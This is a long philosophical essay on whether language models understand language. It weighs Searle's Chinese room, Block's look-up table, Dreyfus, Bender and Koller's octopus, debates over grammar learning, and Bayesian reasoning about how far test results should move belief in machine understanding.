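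The memorising answer assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing in him does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two reasons for doubting this, from the philosophers Jack Copeland and David Cole. Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve tensor equations that let us catch cricket balls, though few of us could solve one ourselves. Cole imagines asking the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The replies would not describe Searle's height or breakfast, and the beliefs they expressed would come from the program. So if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, and his ignorance is not good evidence that no one does.

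These objections expose a gap in Searle's argument, but they do not show that anything in the room understands Chinese. He is right that good answers alone cannot settle the question, because the dispute is about whether good answers are enough for understanding.

The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with the world. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only following rules. He also noted that anyone who thinks contact with the world is necessary has given up the claim that a program is enough. He seems right about this, but a supporter of the history requirement can agree that a program is not enough and still think that a robot could understand.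 The rest of his answer has the same gap as before, because he infers that the robot does not understand from the fact that the man inside it does not.

Searle also argued that people confuse simulating a mind with having one. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to get them wet. But simulating some activities seems to amount to doing them. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a person who follows written instructions for playing chess and need not know the game. The paper machine seems to play chess, not just simulate it, because it makes real moves in a real game. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or chess, and better answers from the room would not help them decide.

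### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose workings are much simpler than a brain's or a language model's. He wanted to refute the view that intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than somebody else.

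Block imagined programmers listing every conversation that could be typed within an hour and in which one side's contributions make sense. For consistency, they might write that side as his Aunt Bertha would. An interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator replies with C, and the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. The machine can continue for an hour whatever the interrogator says, yet Block thought that it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

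Unlike LOOK-UP, Block's table has no missing entries, so a defender of an ability-based account cannot point to a question it would fail during an hour-long conversation. If the table is not intelligent, intelligence cannot consist in the capacity to hold such a conversation. The same seems true of understanding, because someone who understands only English could memorise responses in Chinese, as Block noted.

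*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, maintains that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. To defend this view, a critic has to find a fault in the machine's behaviour even though all its replies are sensible. One candidate is that the machine can converse for only an hour. Block responded that people have limits too, since no human could pass a five-hundred-year conversation test.

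Nobody could build the table for even one hour. Block started from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposed, quite arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the table only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were the same thing as the capacity to converse, nothing could conceivably have the capacity without the intelligence.

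The impossibility of building the table matters much more to someone who treats behaviour only as evidence of intelligence. Behaviour is weak evidence when something unintelligent could easily have produced it. In one of Block's examples, a man plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board. His brilliant chess is no evidence of his own ability, because almost anyone could do the same. But a machine that converses sensibly for an hour on subjects of the interrogator's choosing cannot be using Block's table, because the table cannot be built. The fact that the table is possible in principle is therefore not a good reason to distrust the conversation as evidence.

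Block's lookup-table argument gives more reason to distrust a narrow test than a broad one. A table needs only 50 entries to pass a test of 50 fixed questions, and anyone who obtains the answers can make one. Block also suggested that a smaller table combined with tricks like ELIZA's might be enough to match an ordinary person who gets bored and misreads things. A performance is therefore stronger evidence of intelligence when the testers could have asked many different questions and the answers were not available beforehand.

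Block's conclusion is more favourable to machines than Searle's. Block thought that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, though he could not say exactly what that was, and he expected an intelligent machine to have mechanisms for learning and solving problems. What researchers find inside a machine should therefore be able to persuade a sceptic who relies on Block, but it will not persuade one who relies on Searle if what they find is a program.

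### Understanding that requires experience

Another argument that no performance could answer is that understanding requires conscious experience, which no performance guarantees. On this view, even perfect scores, like those of Goldstein and Stanovsky's imaginary chatbot Z, would not guarantee understanding.

Searle came to describe the Chinese room in similar terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote in 2010 that it had shown that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness or intentionality, the philosophers' term for being about something. But his 1980 paper mentions consciousness only in passing, and its argument concerns meaning. Someone who rejects the link between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

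To conclude from the experience requirement that machines fail to understand, a sceptic must also show that machines have no experience, and it is hard to see how to do that. A sceptic who holds that excellent performance cannot show that a machine has experience cannot cite poor performance to show that it lacks it. Without a theory of which physical systems are conscious, it is reasonable to conclude that we do not know whether machines meet the requirement. The writer Robert Wright says much the same in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, and suggests that on this definition the question may stay open forever.

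### Whether insulation is a fault

Wright would drop the requirement that a machine be conscious in order to understand, because he thinks it makes the argument against machine understanding "impervious to counterargument". He prefers to define understanding as processing information in ways that are functionally comparable to what the brain does when people understand. Researchers could then investigate whether a machine understands without first settling whether it is conscious. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent. He is mainly concerned with the social and moral consequences of taking a model's output at face value.

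On the other side, one can argue that a claim about what understanding is need not be tested against engineering results. No measurement could overturn the proof that no fraction equals the square root of two, and that is not a flaw in the proof. Searle presented his argument in the same way. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he concluded that since programs are formal and minds have contents, it "follows immediately" that a program cannot by itself constitute a mind.

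The comparison with a proof is fair, but a proof establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true. Searle said that at one level the claim that form does not suffice for content is true by definition, because formal elements are defined as having no content of their own. Read this way, the claim is undeniable, but it leaves open whether a running computer contains only formal elements in that sense. If the claim is instead that no arrangement of symbols, however complex, could produce content, it is a substantial claim about the world, and its main support is our reaction to the Chinese room thought experiment.

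Another complaint about insulated claims, that a property with no observable consequences explains nothing, does not quite fit the Chinese room. Searle's understanding of English explains his English answers, while the rule book explains his Chinese ones. The answers are equally good, but anyone who opened the door could see that he produced them differently. Observations of how a machine works can still bear on Searle's and Block's claims, even though its performance cannot.

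The complaint is more damaging to the experience requirement, at least for people who think two systems could match in all their behaviour and inner workings while only one had experience. These people could not learn from any finding about a machine whether it had experience. They might still be right, and the difference might matter a great deal to somebody whose closest friend is a chatbot, but it would not help a doctor decide whether to trust a diagnosis.

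Sceptics sometimes forget that if no success would count against their claim, they cannot cite failures in its favour. Wright mentions a language model that correctly named Tom Cruise's mother but, when asked about her by name, could not say who her son was. This is a reason to doubt that the model had a good grasp of family relations. But someone who relies on the Chinese room argument cannot cite it in support, because Searle's conclusion would be the same if the model had answered both questions correctly.

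### How a capability could still matter

Wright also thinks that language models have fatally undermined Searle's argument, because they do more than shuffle symbols. The rule book in Searle's room only contains instructions for turning some symbols into others. During training, a language model builds something like a map of words, in which a list of numbers called a vector gives each word's position. Wright's simplified example maps animals by lethality and speed, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). Real maps have thousands of dimensions, and "shoe" ends up nearer to "boot" than to "tree". Wright concludes that the vectors represent much of what words mean, so the model has content as well as form. On this argument, a model's fluency matters as a clue to the structure that produces it.

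Searle had already answered a similar argument about neural networks from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. He imagined a "Chinese gym" full of men who speak only English and together carry out the operations of a network. None of them understands Chinese. One man could do all the work himself, since a machine that takes one step at a time can compute anything a parallel machine can. Searle could likewise multiply and add the numbers in Wright's vectors as instructed without learning which list stood for tigers. In Wright's example, we know that 10 means very fast only because Wright labelled the axis. Rapaport accordingly counts all relations among a model's own words and tokens as syntax, and uses "semantics" only for relations between the system and the world.

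Wright adds that some models now have such a relation, because a user can point a phone's camera at an apple and the model will identify it and suggest desserts. This looks like semantics in Rapaport's sense. But Searle could reply, as he did to the robot reply, that the camera only supplies more symbols.

Learned structure is therefore consistent with the premise that programs are formal, since each step is still arithmetic that a person could do without knowing what it was about. But learned structure does show that "it only shuffles symbols" is a poor reason to deny that a model understands. Rapaport points out that one could equally describe a human brain as a system for firing neurons, and almost everyone agrees that those firings yield meaning. Describing the individual steps does not settle whether the whole system understands. Searle's argument has to rely on the premise that form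 does not suffice for content, which supporters of a model-based account need not accept. For them, a map like Wright's is the right kind of evidence, provided that the model uses the map.

Capabilities might also weaken the intuition behind that premise. In 1980 no program could do what Searle supposed, so his readers had to imagine one. The natural picture is a man with a thick book. Suppose instead that he computes a language model's output by hand, and that the model has 100 billion weights, each used once per token. At one multiplication a second, he would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single token. He would unsurprisingly feel no understanding of Chinese while doing this, and this is little evidence about the process as a whole.

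Searle could reply that a slow program is still the same program, and that scale makes no difference in principle. But other thought experiments suggest that someone in the man's position is badly placed to judge whether the whole system understands. The philosopher William Lycan imagined shrinking to the size of a molecule and standing inside a person's sensory cortex. The molecules bouncing around would look nothing like an experience, though the person might be having one. Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious, and argued that they would find it implausible that together they produced someone who understood English. Block thought one could design examples that avoid Lycan's objection, but he agreed with Lycan that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate.

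Real machines can also change people's intuitions for bad reasons, as ELIZA did. Many people now find it natural to say that a chatbot understands them, but this is therefore weak evidence against Searle. A better reason to revise the intuition would be a relevant difference between the imagined machine and the real one, such as learned structure in place of a list of rules. Even this would only weaken the support for Searle's premise, not show that the premise is false.

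Block's verdict on his table is harder to weaken in this way. He specified exactly how the table works and judged it unintelligent because its processing is so simple. A language model that converses well without such a table shows there are other ways to produce the behaviour, but it does not make the table any more intelligent.

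## Arguments that predicted failure

Some sceptics argued that machines of a certain kind would fail at something observable. If such machines succeed, some part of the argument must be wrong. It is often hard to tell which part, because these arguments combine a view of what language or understanding is with an expectation about how a machine that lacks it will behave.

### Dreyfus on rule-based programs

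The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, when most AI programs ran on hand-written rules. He thought their designers were wrong to rely on an old philosophical assumption, that practical knowledge consists of facts and rules that somebody could write down. He argued that which facts matter depends on the situation, and that any rule for picking out the relevant ones would need another rule for when to apply it.

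A customer who says "the soup is cold" is usually complaining. A programmer can write a rule for that, but must then add exceptions for gazpacho and for a cook who has just turned on the stove. People manage without such lists, and Dreyfus thought this was because their bodies, needs and long familiarity with ordinary life let them see what matters without working it out.

He therefore expected rule-based programs to do well where somebody could settle in advance which facts were relevant, as in simple games, and to get stuck on everyday language. He was right about language. The linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) recall in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that early researchers expected formal grammars to be the basis of machine translation and question answering. Despite many attempts, the rules often failed to capture the exceptions and complexity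 of language as people use it, and the systems that eventually worked learned from data.

Dreyfus did less well on chess. He doubted that programs could get very far by searching through possible moves, because a master sees a promising move without working through the alternatives. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through an enormous number of positions. A defender of Dreyfus can reply that chess is a closed formal game and that Deep Blue did not play it as a master does. This reply may save his account of human skill, but the defender has then conceded that a machine can play superb chess without that skill.

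Language models are a harder case. Nobody writes their rules, so their fluency does not contradict Dreyfus's view of rules, and arguably supports it. But in a 1992 edition of the book, he also argued that a neural network would learn to generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a humanlike body. Language models have no such body, yet they can converse on almost any subject. One could plausibly say that they borrow a sense of what matters from the people who wrote their training text, but this is a new claim, and Dreyfus's argument gave no reason to expect the borrowing to work so well.

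### The octopus

The computational linguists Bender and Koller made the best-known prediction about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They objected to papers that described models such as BERT as understanding language. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the argument began with a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018.

By form, Bender and Koller mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and communicative intent, which is whatever a speaker is trying to convey or get done. They write it as

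M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. Each member of M pairs an expression with an intent that somebody could use it to convey. For example, one pair might join "it's cold in here" with the wish that somebody close the window. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Intents are usually about things outside language, such as windows.

*Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. Its training data contains expressions but not the communicative intents behind them. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the two. They conclude that such a system has "a priori no way to learn meaning", because a relation can't be learned from examples of only one side.

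Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Later it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it, O can reply convincingly with the sort of praise B has given before. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller expected O to fail here, because it cannot connect "bear" and "stick" with anything in the world.

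They also gave a plea about a bear to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019, and its replies were no help. Current chatbots normally respond to the same plea with usable advice, such as to back away slowly and hold the sticks up to look larger.

A defender of the argument might call this comparison unfair, because O had read only two islanders' messages, whereas a chatbot has learned from camping guides and probably from discussions of the octopus paper itself. This is a good objection to using the bear as a test today, but a tester can easily invent a stranger emergency. Models have also solved mathematical problems that nobody had published, so recall cannot explain all their successes.

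Another defence is that giving good advice about bears doesn't require meaning after all. Bender and Koller explained O's success at small talk by saying that A reads meaning into its replies. This explanation is less convincing when the advice works. If A survives because of what O told her, O's replies must have reflected something about how bears and sticks behave, whatever A read into them. But O could have picked up such facts from patterns in text without any communicative intent, so Bender and Koller could still deny that it understood her.

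Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, calls this type of position "axiomatic rejection". If language models by definition cannot understand, any comprehension test a model passes must be a bad test, and we might have to discard many tests we now accept for people, which Trott considers a radical consequence. But he credits Bender and Koller with giving examples of what would at least partly satisfy them, which he thinks Searle never did for the Chinese room.

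### "Stochastic parrots"

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the most famous label for this view. They meant that a model stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely the pieces are to occur together, without any reference to meaning.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, think the parrot label suited early language models but not reasoning models. A reasoning model can test the steps it writes out, find some of its own errors and use what it has written to continue. They point out that a parrot gains no information from its own utterances. They also worry that people who think of the models as parrots will underestimate the risks of using them. But they do not conclude that the models understand in a philosophically demanding sense, because they think reasoning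 turned out not to require it.

People use the label "stochastic parrot" to make two claims. One is that a model can only repeat and recombine what it has read. New mathematical results are strong evidence against this, unless "recombine" also covers everything mathematicians do. The other is that a model has no communicative intent, which no output could contradict, however good. Bender and Alex Hanna still held in 2025 that the models only manipulate form, without understanding or intent. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, calls the label an insult to people's intelligence and asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are all too credulous to recognise a parrot. But ELIZA also convinced people that it understood them, so users' impressions are weak evidence that ChatGPT does.

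*Language Models Model Language* (2025) accepts the label "parrots" for language models but reverses its point. If language is simply the totality of texts, as the linguist Witold Mańczak held, then these models have shown what language was all along. But this argument depends on Mańczak's account of language, which Bender and Koller reject from the start.

### Can a system that learns from strings learn grammar?

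The third argument is about grammar, which is only part of what people mean by understanding a language. It is useful here because its predictions were unusually specific.

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky contrasted "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Both are nonsense, but only the first is grammatical. He assumed that neither had ever occurred in English, and argued that any statistical model would therefore treat them as equally remote from English. Many linguists concluded that grammar required formal rules operating on structured symbols. As late as 2015, Martin Everaert and colleagues claimed that statistical approaches could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without certain built-in formal structures.

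Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply to 25 commentaries on their article in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They think many of the objections rest on what they call the String Statistics Strawman:

1. Language is a formal system that generates grammatical sentences from structured representations.
2. Language models are statistical models that learn from surface strings, as Markov models did. (A simple Markov model predicts the next word from the few words before it.)
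3. Chomsky established in 1957 that the statistics of surface strings are not enough to characterise language in this sense.
4. Therefore language models do not model language in this sense.

They argue that the conclusion does not follow, because a system that learns from strings may represent more than strings. Children learn from sounds, but nobody concludes that they can represent only patterns of sound. Working with probabilities does not rule out structure either. Some grammars build a sentence as a tree of nested phrases and attach a probability to each rule for building the tree. So language models could learn grammatical structure, and researchers have to find out whether they do.

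Researchers test whether a language model has learned grammar by comparing the probabilities it gives to sentences that differ only in the relevant respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet *are* on the table" and the same sentence with "is". The sentences must be closely matched because probability also depends on how common the words are. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired", which has rarer words, about 2⁻⁵⁵. That makes the ungrammatical string about 64 times as probable. In one set of matched comparisons that Futrell and Mahowald report, GPT-2 always preferred the right verb after a plural subject and preferred it 79% of the time after a singular one. People get 85% on this task.

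In a stricter experiment, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on English-like text in which every verb came directly after its subject. The text was consistent with two rules, that a verb agrees with its subject or that it agrees with the nearest noun. They then tested the models on sentences such as "The key to the cabinets is on the table", where the rules require different verb forms. The models tended to make the verb agree with the subject, though the training text never separated the two. This is strong evidence against the view that the models only repeat word sequences.

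Some results are less favourable. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that even a simple word-counting model does fairly well on parts of one popular grammar test, so those parts are poor evidence of grammatical knowledge. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) finds that models are sensitive to several structural constraints but less consistent on questions such as "What did Mary buy and John sell?", where "what" is the object of both verbs. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that models judge the acceptability of sentences nearly as well as humans and do better than humans at grammatical agreement, but that their performance falls quickly on material unlike their training data.

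### The critics' replies

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call the models "useless for linguistics". They conclude that a language model may quack like a duck but "in its current probabilistic form, it can never be one". They argue that human language is a computational system inside the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought. These structures determine meaning, and a person may or may not express them in words. A language model, they say, analyses only the "flattened" strings that come out, as the mathematician Andrei Markov did with the vowels and consonants of a Pushkin poem in 1913. They add that models need vast amounts of text and power, while children need little input.

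Part of Bolhuis and colleagues' case is a testable claim that people readily distinguish real languages from "impossible" ones, while language models do not. The rules of an impossible language depend on counting words instead of on phrases. For example, "not" might have to be the fourth word of every sentence. They cite experiments in which models learned reversed English text just as well as normal English.

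Futrell and Mahowald cite an experiment they ran with Julie Kallini and others, in which every impossible variant was harder for the models than English. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, respond that the difficult variants were simply more complex or random. The evidence about people is not clear-cut either. Futrell and Mahowald say that volunteers in a 2003 study, which Bolhuis and colleagues cite for its brain scans, learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language.

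This dispute matters more for whether models learn the way children do than for whether they have learned English grammar. Someone who could also learn languages that no child could learn would still know English just as well.

*Machine yearning*, a commentary by Elliot Murphy and three colleagues published with Futrell and Mahowald's article, disputes the evidence more directly. It argues that the models have not mastered syntax and "fail to capture fundamental principles of linguistic structure". It cites studies in which models favoured linear word order over deeper structure, and in which what models learned about English and Norwegian questions diverged from what people know. It also cites models that accepted "Eight eighteen resigned seventeen this eight twenty-one any ten warning" as grammatical.

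Some of the tests in Murphy's earlier work seem unreasonable. In one, a model had to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical, supposing that "glart" could mean either a group of aliens or the act of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald were unsure of the answer themselves, although they report that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended one and noted an ambiguity in the question. Another test required a sentence diagram in a particular theory's notation. Lupyan remarks that his five-year-old uses language very well but cannot draw one. These objections do not apply to "Eight eighteen resigned", which most English speakers would reject without any training in linguistics.

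Murphy and colleagues also argue that fluency proves little because neural networks are universal function approximators: a large enough network can fit almost any pattern. They compare this to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, circles upon circles that could reproduce any planet's path without explaining why it moved that way. This argument is hard to reconcile with the older prediction of failure. If success was guaranteed, predicting failure was a mistake, and present failures are puzzling. Nor does universal approximation guarantee success. Some setting of a network's weights would fit English, but training might not find it, and a network trained only on adjacent subjects and verbs might mishandle separated ones.

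### The "As Good As It Gets Assumption"

Other commentators raised limits that Futrell and Mahowald largely accept: research relies too much on English, the models learn from far more words than a child hears, and many models have had no practice at communicating with anyone. But they argue that it is a mistake to treat these present limits as limits in principle, and they call this mistake the As Good As It Gets Assumption.

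Their historical example is a 1980s neural network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince criticised it in 1988, partly because it coded the sounds of words clumsily, in units called Wickelphones. The criticism was correct, but later networks did without Wickelphones. Someone who thought neural networks needed them would have given up on the whole approach for a bad reason.

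The opposite assumption, that every present limit will disappear, is no better supported. Futrell and Mahowald accept that further research might show their own position to be too optimistic. Also, not every pessimist relies on the assumption that present limits will last. Besides citing what today's models get wrong, Bolhuis and colleagues argue that a probabilistic model of strings is the wrong type of system. The right reply is that such a model can represent structure, not that next year's model will be better.

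### What a failed prediction refutes

All three arguments have a core claim and some auxiliary claims, which connect the core to something that people can observe. For the octopus, these are:

- C, the core claim: meaning is a relation between form and intent, which nobody can learn from form alone.
- A₁: the machine learns from form alone.
- A₂: giving useful help in an unfamiliar emergency requires a grasp of meaning.

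Together they imply F, that the machine will fail to help:

(C and A₁ and A₂) → F

If the machine helps, F is false, so at least one of C, A₁ and A₂ must be false, but logic does not determine which. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who pointed out that scientists always test claims in groups.

People still need good reasons for choosing which claim to keep when a prediction fails. Astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew of all the planets. They calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. When Mercury also strayed, astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit with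 a new theory of gravity. Keeping Newton's theory was reasonable in both cases at first, because it had much other support and the new assumption could be checked. It became less reasonable for Mercury as searches for Vulcan failed.

As in the Neptune case, defenders of formal grammar can keep their core claim, that language depends on formal structure, and give up the claim that statistical learners cannot acquire it. The linguist Tom McCoy argues in another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald that language models may succeed partly because they have learned such structures. He and his colleagues trained a network on many artificial languages that followed a formal theory of syllables. It could then learn a new syllable pattern from 100 examples, whereas a standard network needed 20,000. This shows that a network can contain such a theory and benefit from it. Researchers can investigate whether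 ordinary language models do the same.

Futrell and Mahowald would count a positive answer as a striking victory for formal grammar, but they do not think the success of language models is itself evidence for it. Someone who worked on neural networks in the 1980s could now say "I knew it could work", while a defender of formal grammar could not. This seems right, because a theory can survive a failed prediction without deserving credit for the result that rival theories predicted.

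The octopus argument is harder to revise in this way. Bender and Koller derive C from their definition of meaning and a claim about what a learner can infer from text, not from the bear example, so they could reasonably keep C and reject A₂. But they would then need to say which tasks do require meaning, so that others could test the new claim. If no task requires it, C becomes an insulated claim, like Searle's conclusion about the Chinese room, and GPT-2's useless replies no longer support it.

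### Whether current systems still fit the octopus's premise

Defenders could also reject A₁, because most current systems have learned from more than strings of text. Trott notes that Bender and Koller themselves allowed for partial understanding in models that learn from images or social interaction. Their definition of a language model excludes many of the products that people now call language models.

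How much the extra training matters depends on what it adds. A captioned photograph connects "bear" with how bears look, which the octopus could never learn from the cable. Searle would call the image more symbols, but Bender and Koller's objection was that the octopus had access only to language. When people rank a model's answers, they give it some information about whether each answer did what they wanted, which is at least related to communicative intent. That information is very limited, though, because a ranking does not explain why one answer was better. Futrell and Mahowald expect AI agents to provide a richer setting, since an agent that has to complete a task for somebody may need goals of its own.

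Bender and Koller imagined a model that had read all the Java code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, but had never seen what any program did when it ran. They thought it unreasonable to expect this model to work out a program's output, because a program's meaning is what it does, and the code alone does not contain that. Kempt and Lavie describe how developers now train reasoning models with rewards that depend on whether a computer can verify the answer. For software, this can mean running the code, which gives the model some contact with what programs do. On Bender and Koller's terms, such a model may have learned some of the meaning of Java, though this training would not give it the meaning of an English word such as "bear".

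Sceptics who apply the octopus argument to current systems therefore need a further argument, for instance that a photograph or a ranking is too little contact with the world. But the success of these systems doesn't refute Bender and Koller either, because their claim was about systems that learn from form alone. A fairer test would use a model trained only on text. It need not be a raw pretrained model, which Lupyan calls a lousy conversationalist. He reports from preliminary tests that further training on even a small set of written instructions and answers seems to give models abilities that the examples do not directly teach, such as producing grammatical nonsense on request. That training is still string prediction, so the resulting model would fit the premise of the octopus argument.

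Researchers could describe a wide range of strange emergencies to a model trained only on text and compare its responses with those of a model that had also learned from images and feedback. If only the second model gave useful help, Bender and Koller's prediction would be much more plausible than it is now. If both gave equally useful help, it would be hard to argue that such help requires the kind of meaning they had in mind.

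## How far a new result should move a belief

If the model trained only on text passed such a test, giving sound advice in nearly every emergency, Bender and Koller's prediction would have failed. But someone who had been unsure whether such models understand anything would still have to decide how much more likely it now seemed that they do.

Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence and write it as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes its subject as the study of how credences ought to behave, including how they ought to change with new evidence.

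### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Let U be the claim that a system understands some target, and let E be a result, such as a passed test. P(U) is a person's credence in U before they learn the result, and P(U | E) is their credence afterwards. P(E | U) is how probable the result is if the system does understand. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, where odds of 3 to 1 mean the same as a credence of 0.75:

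P(U | E) / P(not U | E) = [P(U) / P(not U)] × [P(E | U) / P(E | not U)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

A sealed box contains either LOOK-UP, the table of measured falls, or EQUATION, the formula. A tester thinks the two equally likely. The tester asks how far an object falls in two seconds and gets roughly the right distance. Either machine would have given that answer, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the tester has learned nothing about which machine is inside. Then the tester asks about 2.5 seconds, and the answer is right again. EQUATION would certainly get this right. LOOK-UP could do so only if an engineer had programmed it to estimate values missing from its table, and the tester thinks there was a 10% chance of that. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.1 = 10, so the odds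 become 10 to 1, and the tester's credence that the box contains EQUATION rises from 0.5 to about 0.91.

A result therefore supports understanding only to the extent that it is more probable with understanding than without it. How impressive the task looks does not directly affect this. Passing a very hard test is good evidence of understanding only if systems without understanding would probably fail it. The same pass may also be weaker evidence for a machine than for a person, since a machine may have ways of passing without understanding that a person lacks.

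The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that E, the evidence a person updates on, should contain everything they have newly learned. Someone who hears of GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 should not update on that score alone if they also know about the model's much lower score on the neutral setup.

### Which account is right, and whether the system meets it

A tester who opens the box can find out exactly how the machine works and still not know whether it understands falling objects, because they may be unsure which account of understanding is right. The following formula keeps this uncertainty separate from uncertainty about the machine:

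P(U) = Σ P(Tᵢ) P(U | Tᵢ)

Tᵢ is the claim that a particular account is right. P(Tᵢ) is the weight that a person gives to that account, and P(U | Tᵢ) is the chance that the system understands if the account is right. The person multiplies the two numbers for each account and adds up the products. The accounts must exclude one another and cover all the possibilities. (Some philosophers would deny that an account can have a probability, because people with different accounts may only be using the word "understand" differently.)

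As an invented example, Ruth wonders whether a new AI system understands algebra. She gives a weight of 0.4 to an ability-based account and 0.3 to a model-based one. She gives 0.15 to the view that understanding also requires the right history, and 0.15 to the view that it also requires experience. If the ability-based account is right, she thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the system understands algebra. For the other three, her figures are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. So

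P(U) = (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.15 × 0.1) + (0.15 × 0.05) = 0.3125

The system now takes a long exam of unfamiliar problems. Ruth thinks it is equally likely to pass or fail, whichever account of understanding is right. On the ability-based account, she expects a system that understands algebra to pass with probability 0.9 and one that doesn't to pass with probability 0.1, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 9. On the model-based account, the ratio is only 3, because she thinks a system could pass more easily without the right internal model than without the ability. On the last two accounts, the ratio is 1, because her doubts on those accounts concern the system's contact with the world and its experience, which the exam does not test.

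If the system passes, her odds on the ability-based account rise from 1:1 to 9:1, a credence of 0.9. On the model-based account, they rise from 3:7 to 9:7, a credence of 0.5625. The remaining results are in the table.

| Account | Weight | Chance before the exam | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance after a pass | Chance after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability-based | 0.4 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
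| Model-based | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.5625 | 0.0375 |
| History also required | 0.15 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience also required | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Overall | 1 | 0.3125 | about 2.7 | 0.551 | 0.074 |

A pass takes Ruth from slightly under one in three to slightly better than even. The overall ratio of 2.7 is much lower than 9, although she thinks the exam is an excellent test of ability, because it also reflects her doubts about whether ability is what matters. (The ratios of exactly 1 are a simplification. History and experience are additions to an ability or a model, so a pass should make it at least slightly more probable that the system meets those views as well.)

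### Success and failure have to balance

Before the exam, Ruth thought a pass and a fail equally likely. The average of the two credences she might end up with is

(0.5 × 0.55125) + (0.5 × 0.07375) = 0.3125

which is exactly where she started. This holds for any numbers, because the laws of probability require that

P(U) = P(E) P(U | E) + P(not E) P(U | not E)

If a pass would raise her credence, a fail must lower it, because the average of her possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her current one. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a page on the forum LessWrong, explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must therefore be balanced by a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

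Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit who heard the confessions of accused witches in seventeenth-century Germany, saw accusers treat both a wicked life and a good one as signs of a woman's guilt. They counted the good life against her because, they said, witches try to appear virtuous. Anyone who attended a single trial would have heard only one of these arguments, and it might have sounded reasonable.

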